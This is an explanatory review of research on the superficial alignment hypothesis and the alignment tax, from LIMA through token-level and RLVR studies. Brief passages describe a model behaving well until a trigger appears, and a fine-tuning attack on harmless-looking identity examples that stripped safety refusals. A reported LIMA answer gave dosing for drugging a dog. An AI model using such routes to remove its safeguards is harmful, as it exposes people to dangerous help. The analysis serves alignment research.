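# The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis and the Size of the Alignment Tax

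## Up to May 2023: the alignment tax and the LIMA experiment

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a large language model acquires almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, and that the later work of turning it into a chat assistant mostly teaches it a format for its answers. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), short for "Less Is More for Alignment", named the hypothesis and first tested it experimentally. If the hypothesis is right, making an assistant should take little data and leave the model's abilities largely intact. The second prediction bears on an older worry in AI safety, the alignment tax, which is the capability that a model loses when its developers align it. "Alignment" in this literature usually means making a model a helpful and reasonably safe assistant, which is less than giving it good values.

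### From base model to assistant

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) pretrained their models on 400 billion tokens, mostly web pages and books, with about 10% Python code. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's base model GPT-3 a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and it produced three more requests for stories.

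A user can steer a base model by putting instructions or worked examples in its prompt. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A test is few-shot if the prompt contains worked examples and zero-shot if it contains none.

Post-training, by contrast, changes the weights. Ouyang and colleagues built their assistant, InstructGPT, in three steps. Some 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on a set of about 13,000 prompts; this is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For a further set of 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked several responses from best to worst, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict which response a contractor would prefer. They then adjusted the fine-tuned model by trial and error so that its responses scored well with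 the reward model. Learning from such rankings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the final step the training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}\left[\log\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(x)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score for response *y* to prompt *x*, and each π gives the probability a model assigns to a text. The β term penalises the new model for diverging from the fine-tuned one. The γ term continues training the model on ordinary pretraining text, and plain RLHF sets γ to zero.

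Fine-tuning took far less computation than pretraining. The SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the RLHF model 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

### The alignment tax in 2021 and 2022

The computer scientist Paul Christiano used the term "alignment tax" in a talk in August 2019 and credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky; Wiktionary's *alignment tax* gives no earlier use. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* defines the term broadly, as any extra resources or lost performance involved in making an AI system aligned. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, divided the tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* into lost performance, development effort and delay before release. Lost performance is the part that matters for the superficial alignment hypothesis. A capability has a performance tax if the aligned model performs worse on it than the base model.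 Leike also suggested measuring this loss in computation. For example, if the aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one to match the base model, the tax is 100%.

The size of the tax matters because a high one gives people a reason to use the more capable, unaligned model, as Ouyang and colleagues explained. Measuring it fairly is difficult because a developer can lower the tax by aligning the model less. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) therefore defines it as the capability lost in reaching a fixed safety target. The early studies simply applied one recipe and compared benchmark scores with and without it. Their figures are now outdated because they come from models far weaker than current ones, but they were what was known when LIMA appeared.

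Askell and colleagues, at Anthropic, began with the mildest intervention, a prompt. It contained about 4,600 words of invented dialogue, split into 14 conversations with a polite, accurate assistant. On two tests of writing Python functions, small models did clearly worse with this prompt before the question, while models of 13 and 52 billion parameters (13B and 52B) did somewhat better. On Lambada, a test of word prediction, the prompt slightly lowered the scores of models of every size, though trivial changes to question formatting affected scores much more. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive interventions might still reduce performance.

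RLHF did have an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT trained with plain RLHF scored below GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including SQuADv2 and DROP (questions about a passage of text), French-to-English translation, and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation). They then set γ above zero, which mixed pretraining text into the RLHF updates, and the scores mostly recovered. The scores for the 175B models were as follows.

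| Benchmark | Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | Plain RLHF | RLHF with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| | few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| | few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| | few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
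| HellaSwag (% correct) | zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| | few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

On DROP, without examples in the prompt, the SFT model lost over 40% of GPT-3's score, and the pretraining mix barely helped the RLHF model. With a few examples in the prompt, the SFT model matched GPT-3 and the mixed RLHF model came within two points of it. A handful of examples could not have taught the models to reason about passages, so much of the apparent loss probably came from their no longer answering in the expected form. But the plain RLHF model's deficits on SQuADv2 and translation stayed large even with examples, so either it had lost more than the answer format or a few examples were not enough to restore it.

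Ouyang and colleagues also tried holding the 1.3B model closer to its starting point by raising β to 100 times its usual value, but its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover. Doubling the length of training, even with the pretraining mix, lowered the same model's scores on both tests from above GPT-3's level to slightly below it. The size of the tax therefore depended on the training recipe and on how long training lasted.

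The alignment tax also depended on model size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues ran RLHF on seven Anthropic models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters and tested them on general knowledge, trivia, common sense and story completion. They found what they called "severe" taxes in the small models. The 13B and 52B models scored higher than their base versions on zero-shot tests and about the same on few-shot tests. However, nearly all the human feedback concerned text from 52B models, so the small models trained on judgments of writing unlike their own. The large models' gains were also modest, and on a programming test, a base code model with a good prompt did slightly better than the RLHF version.

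When a bonus disappears once the base model sees a few examples, RLHF seems to have helped the model understand the request without changing its underlying skill. Bai and colleagues asked whether RLHF teaches new skills or narrows the model to "a sub-distribution of existing behaviors". They had noticed that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original's. This is expected for small changes, because the divergence grows with the square of the change while the reward grows in proportion to it. They conjectured that training within this regime only selects among behaviours the model already has. A year later, Zhou and colleagues stated this idea as a hypothesis, in very similar words.

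### The hypothesis and the experiment

Zhou and colleagues, at Meta AI and three universities, proposed that nearly everything a model knows and can do comes from pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use when it answers people. They concluded that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model.

The hypothesis makes three claims, about where a model's knowledge comes from, what alignment training teaches, and how much data that training needs. Some of these could be true and others false. A model might get all its knowledge from pretraining and still need a great many examples before it answers in a consistent style whatever the user types. Or a thousand examples might be enough to make a good assistant, while a million would make one that can also do things the base model could not.

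To test the corollary, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens in total, with no reinforcement learning. Four hundred examples came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the remaining 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts and uniform responses. They took only top answers with strong scores from Stack Exchange, and dropped any that were very short, very long or in the first person. They often began their own answers by acknowledging the question.

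They then gave 300 new prompts to the resulting model, LIMA, and to five others: GPT-4, Claude, Google's Bard, OpenAI's DaVinci003, and a version of LLaMA 65B they had fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset's 52,000 examples. A second group of the researchers wrote 230 of the prompts, and the other 70 came from Reddit. Crowd workers compared LIMA's response with another model's and marked one, or neither, as significantly better. LIMA's response was preferred or judged equal in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, which had gone through RLHF. LIMA also beat the Alpaca model more often than not. The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's responses and found that 44 met the prompt's requirements and 25 were excellent.

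The LIMA paper tested which properties of the data mattered by fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on different sets and having ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples in each set, varied questions from Stack Exchange gave better results than wikiHow's uniform "how to" questions, though the two sites also differ in other ways. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style added half a point. Increasing the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples 16-fold did not visibly change the grade. But the grading instructions reserved the top mark for answers that use headings, bullet points or numbered lists. The plateau is therefore good evidence that a model picks up presentation quickly, but weak evidence about knowledge, which the scale hardly measured.

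The most persuasive result comes from a smaller experiment on dialogue. LIMA's training set contained no multi-turn conversations, and in 6 of 10 live chats the model lost track of the conversation within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and trained again from the base model. The share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The sample is small, at ten chats, and the researchers graded it themselves. Still, the 30 dialogues seem much more likely to have drawn out an existing ability than to have taught the model to converse from nothing. Adding six examples with unusual formatting demands similarly improved its handling of structured documents such as marketing plans.

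### How much the results prove

The headline percentages overstate how well LIMA did, because "equal or preferred" counts ties as successes. *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made this complaint among others. The crowd workers preferred GPT-4 in 57% of comparisons and Claude in 54%. LIMA beat Claude outright in only 24% of comparisons, and in the other 22% the worker saw no significant difference. The critic proposed treating each worker's preference as a point on a bell curve, with ties in a band around zero. On that assumption, Claude would win about 66% of forced choices, which is some way from parity. LIMA's result is still strong for a model with 1,000 training examples, and a commenter under the post pointed out that GPT-4 was the best model anyone could use at the time.

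The critic's larger complaint was that Zhou and colleagues had run no standard benchmarks, a gap that later researchers filled. The same commenter replied that human judgment is better than most benchmarks, many of which have faulty questions or have leaked into training data. That is a reasonable defence of human judgment in general, but it does not support a claim about knowledge and capabilities. People prefer a model that does what they asked, and a much less capable model can be better at that. Contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3B InstructGPT to those of the 175B GPT-3, although the small model scored 55% on HellaSwag and the large one 78%.

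The comparisons with GPT-4, Claude, Bard and DaVinci003 also mix the effects of pretraining and post-training, because those models were built on different base models from LIMA's. Only the Alpaca model shared LIMA's base, and that comparison shows that 1,000 careful examples beat 52,000 careless ones. Nobody compared LIMA with a version of LLaMA 65B that had gone through full RLHF or heavy training in a skill such as mathematics. Without that comparison, the results show that 1,000 examples can produce good answers, but not how much more training would improve them.

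The experiment does support the claim about where a model's knowledge comes from, for the knowledge that LIMA displayed. LIMA could not have learned such a wide range of facts from 750,000 tokens of forum posts and how-to articles, so nearly all of them must have come from pretraining. Zhou and colleagues went further and took their results as strong evidence about large language models in general.

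### Two meanings of "alignment"

The LIMA paper offers little evidence about safety. Thirteen of the 1,000 training examples showed the assistant fully or partly declining a harmful or toxic request and explaining why. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worst when the intent was implicit. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA suggested an antihistamine and explained the dosing. The LessWrong critic objected that Zhou and colleagues had not tested the rival models on the same prompts and had written most of the prompts themselves. Tests written by a model's developers may miss weaknesses they did not think of.

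The critic also had a theoretical argument against the corollary. A base model imitates the writers of its training text, some of whom were dishonest or malicious. A small set of good answers could equally have come from an honest writer or from a dishonest one who behaves well until some trigger appears, so fine-tuning on those answers cannot determine which one the model imitates. The critic thought RLHF might, because it stops the model from being purely a predictor of text. In a comment thread headed *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a reader answered that the hypothesis had never been about ensuring safe responses. The critic replied that the hypothesis is false if its corollary is, but conceded that Zhou and colleagues had not defined "sufficiently" tuning a model, and that 80% safe responses might be enough for them.

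The reader was right in this exchange, at least about LIMA's purpose. Zhou and colleagues used "alignment" for the step that makes a base model answer in the style of a helpful assistant, while the critic meant a system that can be trusted not to deceive or do harm. Ouyang and colleagues had earlier been careful about the difference, writing that they had aligned GPT-3 to the preferences of their contractors and OpenAI's researchers, not to any broader idea of human values. The resulting model, InstructGPT, followed instructions so well that it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be as biased as possible. The confusion has lasted, and *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, asks researchers to distinguish alignment as an ideal from the "alignment proxies" they measure in experiments.

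The LIMA experiment used whether people liked the model's answers as a proxy for alignment. A model trained on 1,000 examples could pass that test and still behave badly under pressure or in situations unlike any in its training data. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could often draw a weak response from LIMA. Another commenter on LessWrong wrote that a model that gives good responses 99.7% of the time is very different from one that its developers are 99.7% confident will be safe on every input.

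## From December 2023: comparing base and aligned models token by token

The LIMA experiment evaluated whole answers, so it could not show what fine-tuning had changed within them. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared base models with their aligned versions token by token. The two agreed at most positions, which the researchers took as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a handful of tokens can determine the rest of an answer.

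### Base rank

The method starts with the aligned model, which answers a prompt by greedy decoding, always taking its most probable next token. The researchers then give the base model the same prompt and the aligned model's answer up to some position *t*. The base model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the place of the aligned model's token in that list is its base rank:

$$\eta_t = 1+\#\{v : P_{\mathrm{base}}(v\mid q,o_{<t}) > P_{\mathrm{base}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\}$$

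Here *q* is the prompt, *o*ₜ is the token the aligned model chose, and *o*<ₜ is everything it wrote before that token. A position is unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is greater than 3. The token distribution shift is the difference between the two models' probabilities at a position.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the aligned model answers "Great question! The capital is Canberra." The probabilities in this table are invented.

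| Aligned model's token | Base model's likeliest tokens | Base rank | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | What 22%, The 18%, Canberra 15% (Great 1%) | 14 | shifted |
| question | Britain 30%, question 25%, Barrier 9% | 2 | marginal |
| ! | ! 48%, . 21%, 10% | 1 | unshifted |
| The | The 35%, It 14%, Canberra 11% | 1 | unshifted |
| capital | capital 62%, answer 17%, city 4% | 1 | unshifted |
| is | of 70%, is 12%, city 9% | 2 | marginal |
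| Canberra | Canberra 81%, Sydney 7%, the 3% | 1 | unshifted |
| . | . 66%, 18%, ! 4% | 1 | unshifted |

Five of the eight tokens are unshifted, and seven are in the base model's top three. The only shifted token is a pleasantry, and the fact is the base model's first choice.

Lin and colleagues found much the same pattern in real answers. When they compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and 92.2% were among the base model's top three predictions. In an answer about the Chihuahua, the breed's name and most of the details of its weight and length were unshifted. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "Here" and "However", or related to safety, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The researchers also tested Vicuna-7B, which is Llama-2-7B after SFT, and the SFT version of Mistral-7B. They put the shifted share at 5% to 7%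 across the three pairs, but they give 5% to 8% on their project page, which fits the Llama-2 averages better.

The shifts were largest at the start of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the average base rank fell below 5, and towards the end of long answers the base model's probability for the aligned model's token could come close to 1. Some of the decline in shifts probably has little to do with alignment. As an answer gets longer, there are fewer sensible ways to continue it, so any two competent language models should come to agree.

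Base rank also doesn't measure how confident each model is. If the aligned model gives a token 99% and the base model gives it 30%, the position still counts as unshifted as long as the base model gives no other token a higher probability. With greedy decoding, both models would write the same token, but a base model that samples from its probabilities would write a different one 70% of the time.

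### Aligning a base model with a prompt

If alignment mostly teaches style, a prompt that demonstrates the style should have much of the same effect. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt, called URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment"). It is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every question. It starts with a system prompt that describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant in general terms, followed by three example questions and answers. The questions are about renewable energy, interrogating a suspect lawfully, and torturing a friend who stole money. The answers include a greeting, and the two that comply use numbered lists.

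The researchers tested URIAL on 1,000 prompts. GPT-4 graded answers to 800 ordinary requests for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded answers to 200 harmful requests for safety, all on a scale from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparisons, human annotators agreed with the automatic grades 87.8% of the time. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for its tuned version, and Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74 with URIAL, compared with 4.67 for its tuned version. The weaker Llama-2-7B averaged 4.33 with URIAL, below the 4.47 of its chat version.

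Style strongly affected these scores. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a bare question-and-answer template, 3.18 with examples in a plain style, and 4.33 with URIAL. Some of the gain was to be expected, because the clarity and engagement grades depend directly on presentation. But the factuality grade also rose, from 3.14 with the bare template to 4.16 with URIAL, close to the chat version's 4.26. As with LIMA, most of the facts in the answers must have come from pretraining. The researchers thought that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need fine-tuning.

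Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on more models and a harder test, MT-Bench. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. Only 8% of the prompts in the original URIAL test came from MT-Bench. The table gives four of the nine pairs, with the URIAL score first and the tuned model's second.

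| Base model | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 | 6.40 / 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 | 6.50 / 8.99 |

URIAL had the lower average in all nine pairs. It scored higher on the first turn only with Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. The newer models had much larger gaps, mostly because of the second turn.

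These scores probably understate what the base models can do, which weakens them as evidence against the hypothesis. With URIAL, the GPT-4 base model had a lower average score than Llama-2-70B, and it is hard to believe that it had learned less in pretraining. URIAL's examples are all single exchanges, so they don't show the model how to answer a follow-up. When Zhao and colleagues extended the three examples to two turns each, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, though its tuned version scored 7.73. LIMA had similarly improved at multi-turn conversation after 30 dialogues were added to its training data.

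Part of URIAL's success came from the decoding settings. Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding with a penalty on repeated words. With those settings and no examples, the Mistral-7B-v0.2 base model scored 6.61 on the first turn, against 7.00 with URIAL. At a higher temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often, the base model without examples did much worse, while the tuned model's score hardly changed. Fine-tuning had therefore made good answers reliable under random sampling, a change that a comparison of top-ranked tokens can easily miss.

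Zhao and colleagues also tested which parts of URIAL mattered. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.94 on the first turn when the prompt contained the three example answers without their questions, nearly the same as with the full examples. Using example answers taken from unrelated kinds of question lowered the score to 4.13, below the model's score with no examples. The base model seems to have copied the manner of the answers, as the hypothesis would predict.

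As examples were added to the prompt, first-turn scores levelled off at 10 to 30 examples. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B-v0.2 on the same examples gave almost identical first-turn scores up to about 50 examples, after which the fine-tuned model's scores kept improving up to 4,000. The two methods differed more on the second turn, where fine-tuning on single exchanges improved the model's handling of follow-up questions, while adding single exchanges to the prompt made it worse. Prompting is therefore a limited way to draw out what a base model can do, and URIAL's scores are better read as a lower bound on the base model's ability than as a measure of it.

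### Hints about content

A prompted base model can earn a high grade without giving the same answer as the aligned model. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the answers themselves, using 7B models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families and two sets of open-ended questions. They first checked whether alignment had suppressed useful content. On controversial questions, Llama 2's base model usually argued for yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides. When a base answer contained something the chat answer left out, GPT-4 tended to rate the base answer as unhelpful. The chat model's answers had become more uniform but had lost little that a user would want.

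They then tried to make the base model reproduce the chat model's answers. They measured similarity as the number of word stems two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. The base model answered each question five times, and they used the score of the closest match. On the controversial questions, similarity was 0.11 with no examples, 0.24 with URIAL, and 0.26 to 0.27 with examples the chat model had written. Adding a short summary of the target answer raised it to 0.31. Two answers from the chat model to the same question had an average similarity of 0.36. On the second set of questions, drawn from the LIMA data, similarity was 0.33 for the prompt with summaries and 0.34 between the chat model's own answers.

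Lake and colleagues reasoned that a model has a capacity if a natural-language prompt can consistently evoke it, and concluded that aligned behaviour is recoverable from base models without fine-tuning. That test is fair for a fixed prompt like URIAL, but less fair for the summaries, because GPT-4 wrote each one from the answer that the base model was supposed to reproduce. Each summary therefore reveals which points to cover, whether to present both sides and whether to refuse. Its words can also reappear in the base model's answer, which directly raises the overlap. The runs with summaries show that a base model can expand an outline into an assistant's answer, but not that it can produce the outline itself.

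The runs without summaries are therefore the better evidence, and they closed nearly two thirds of the gap between 0.11 and 0.36. Even this comparison favors the base model, because it uses the closest of five attempts against an average. When Lake and colleagues averaged the base model's attempts too, similarity on the controversial questions was only 0.25 with the summaries and at most 0.23 without them. Their results support the finding that some of a base model's answers come close to an aligned model's, but they don't show that its typical answers do.

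### How much a few tokens can change

The comparison by base rank has a similar problem. The 92.2% figure measures agreement on text that the aligned model generated, so the base model never has to begin the answer. Lin and colleagues pointed out that a base model can answer a question fluently once it is given the words "Thank you for asking! The". Without such an opening, it often repeats the question or generates new ones. In the Canberra example, greedy decoding would have started the base model's reply with "What", and it might never have named the capital.

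Small differences at each position also add up over an answer. If every token had an independent 7.8% chance of being shifted, a 100-token answer would contain about eight shifted tokens on average, and only about 3 answers in 10,000 would contain none. Real shifts cluster near the start, so the true share of answers with no shifted tokens is probably higher. Still, the share of shifted tokens can be low even if the base model almost never writes the aligned model's answer unaided.

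Refusals show how much one of these tokens can matter. Whether a reply to a dangerous request begins with "I cannot" or with "First" largely determines what follows. After "I cannot", a base model may well complete the refusal, so most of the remaining tokens would count as unshifted. Of the six qualities that Lin and colleagues graded, safety showed the largest gap between Llama-2-7B and its chat version. The base model scored 1.57 with the bare template, and the chat version scored 5.00. URIAL raised the base model's score to 4.29, and a longer version with eight examples raised it to 4.97. The base model was evidently able to refuse but seldom did so without such prompting. That fits the hypothesis, but the change in behaviour was large from a safety standpoint.

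Training in a skill allows a more direct test of whether sparse shifts have small effects. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, and rewards it for correct ones. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, took the base model Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained with RLVR, one by a method called SimpleRL and one by DAPO, which allows larger changes. The trained models solved problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. At each position in their solutions, the researchers compared the base model's next-token probabilities *P* with the trained model's *Q*, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

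$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and reaches its maximum, log 2, when they have no likely token in common. It was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO.

Meng and colleagues then tested whether the few remaining positions mattered. The base model wrote a solution, but wherever the divergence passed a threshold, the trained model supplied the next token and the base model continued from there. They also ran the reverse experiment, with the trained model writing and the base model supplying tokens. The table shows the results on the 2024 problems, counting only swaps that changed the token.

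| Model writing | Model supplying tokens | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Swapping in 13 tokens per answer from the SimpleRL model raised the base model's accuracy on the 2025 problems from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above the SimpleRL model's own 12.7%. Accuracy rose or fell gradually as the number of swaps grew, and even the first few had a measurable effect.

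By coincidence, 7.8% is also the share of shifted tokens that Lin and colleagues found between Llama-2-7B and its chat version. The two studies measured shifts differently, but the DAPO result shows that changing so small a share of tokens can make the difference between solving 8% of problems and solving 44%. A count of shifted tokens therefore cannot establish that training had only a superficial effect. The tokens' appearance cannot establish this either, because a word like "However" may look purely stylistic and still change what the model writes next. *Sparse but Critical* reports that the base model's substitutes were mostly plausible, and that a human reader would often have thought them interchangeable with the originals, yet they gradually derailed the solution.

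Fine-tuning does not always produce sparse shifts. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-32B by SFT on 42,000 examples distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This changed the probabilities at many more positions than RLVR did, and more often promoted tokens from outside the base model's top three. Lin and colleagues found low shares of shifted tokens after SFT in chat models, and that result may not carry over to models that learn long chains of reasoning by imitation.

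The RLVR results give the hypothesis some support. At high-divergence positions, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. The base model assigned a probability below 1% to only about 5% of DAPO's first choices at these positions. Meng and colleagues concluded that RLVR mostly reweights options that were already plausible under the base model, and steers it towards solutions it could have reached anyway.

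How strongly this supports the hypothesis depends on what "could have reached" means. If a solution required ten particular choices, and the base model made each of them 30% of the time, it would get all ten right in about six attempts per million. Each token would be a familiar option, but the complete solution would still be out of practical reach. The 38 tokens in the first row are also only part of what the base model was missing. It also lacked a way to identify where to depart from its usual choices, and the experiment had to use the trained model at every position to find those places.

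## 2024 to 2026: benchmark tests and a precise definition

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, ran standard benchmarks, which the LIMA experiment had lacked. They found that a model learned the format of an answer from about a hundred examples, while its accuracy kept rising over thousands more. Whether this refutes the hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is defined, and nobody defined it precisely until 2026.

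### Accuracy keeps rising after format levels off

Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on sets of 100 to 10,000 examples, as far as the data for each task allowed. The tasks were mathematics, coding, instruction following and multihop questions, in which the answer to one question is needed to answer the next. For mathematics they used GSM8K, a set of school word problems with 7,500 training examples. Accuracy *P* rose with the number of examples *D* roughly as a power law:

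$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Here *b* is a constant fitted to each model and task. If *b* were 4, ten times as much data would multiply accuracy by about 1.8. The law must eventually fail because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but accuracy kept rising throughout the tested range.

The researchers then had GPT-4o sort the Llama 3 models' wrong answers by type of error. Format errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. This is evidence against the claim that a small set of examples is enough. It is weaker evidence about where the ability came from, because a model can give the same wrong answer whether it lacks a skill or has it and uses it unreliably.

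They also fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples each, one with LIMA's data and the other with examples of the task itself. GPT-4o compared the models' answers using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper.

| Test | Accuracy with LIMA examples | Accuracy with task examples | Judge prefers LIMA version | Judge prefers task version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
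| Multihop questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On GSM8K, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that got most of the problems wrong, apparently because it answered like a chatbot. On the multihop questions, the judge preferred the more accurate model, so preferences are not always misleading.

Another experiment tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended, and wrote a direct and a multihop question about each. For example, one direct question was which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the matching multihop question was who that artist's father is. They compared the base model with a version already fine-tuned on older multihop questions, and supplied the new facts either through further training or in the prompt. Each table cell gives the percentage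 of direct questions answered correctly, then the percentage of multihop questions.

| Model | Without the new facts | Facts added by training | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8 / 12 | 65 / 37 | 49 / 34 |
| Fine-tuned on multihop questions | 32 / 27 | 81 / 55 | 86 / 71 |

Both models learned the facts when trained on them. This contradicts the hypothesis as Raghavendra and colleagues put it, that all knowledge comes from pretraining. It is consistent with the version from Zhou and colleagues, who wrote "almost entirely", which leaves room for 100 facts. Raghavendra and colleagues also concluded that practice in reasoning helps a model absorb new facts. But the fine-tuned model was well ahead before it had seen any of the facts, and training on them raised both models' scores by similar amounts, 57 and 25 points for the base model and 49 and 28 for the fine-tuned one. With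 the facts in the prompt, the fine-tuned model did gain more, by 54 and 44 points against 41 and 22, because post-training had made it better at using information in its prompt.

### Changing only the final choice of token

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate style from substance inside the model. A language model's many layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers *h*, and a final matrix *W* turns *h* into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze all the layers of the base model and trained only a correction to the final matrix:

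$$\text{scores} = (W_{\mathrm{base}}+\Delta W)\,h_{\mathrm{base}}$$

They trained Δ*W* to make the base model's next-token probabilities match those of its chat version. They called whatever the base model gained this way superficial knowledge, because its internal processing of the text had not changed. The table shows the results for Llama 2. "Harmful" is the share of answers to dangerous requests that a GPT judge gave the worst mark.

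| Model | GSM8K correct | Harmful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 66% | 34% |
| 7B fine-tuned on LIMA data | 5.8% | 84% | 42% |
| 7B base with corrected output layer | 14.0% | 0% | 66% |
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 0% | 68% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 80% | 23% |
| 13B base with corrected output layer | 22.6% | 0% | 55% |
| 13B chat | 32.4% | 0% | 71% |

The correction removed harmful answers on one test and toxic answers on another, but it closed only part of the gap in mathematics and truthfulness. With Mistral-7B, it recovered about a quarter of the chat version's gain in mathematics. In one problem about pastry prices, the corrected Llama model set out the steps as neatly as the chat model and got every multiplication right. It then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894, while the chat model gave the correct total of 694.

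Chen and colleagues trained the correction partly on 421 openly harmful requests and tested it on 100 others from the same collection, so the safety result shows only that a model needs little change to refuse familiar kinds of harmful requests. Disguised requests could be harder to refuse, and refusing is a small part of having good values. The safety was also easy to remove, since fine-tuning the 7B chat model on harmless-looking examples that redefined the assistant's identity raised its share of harmful responses from 0% to 96%. Adding a similar correction lowered that share to 8%.

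### Task complexity

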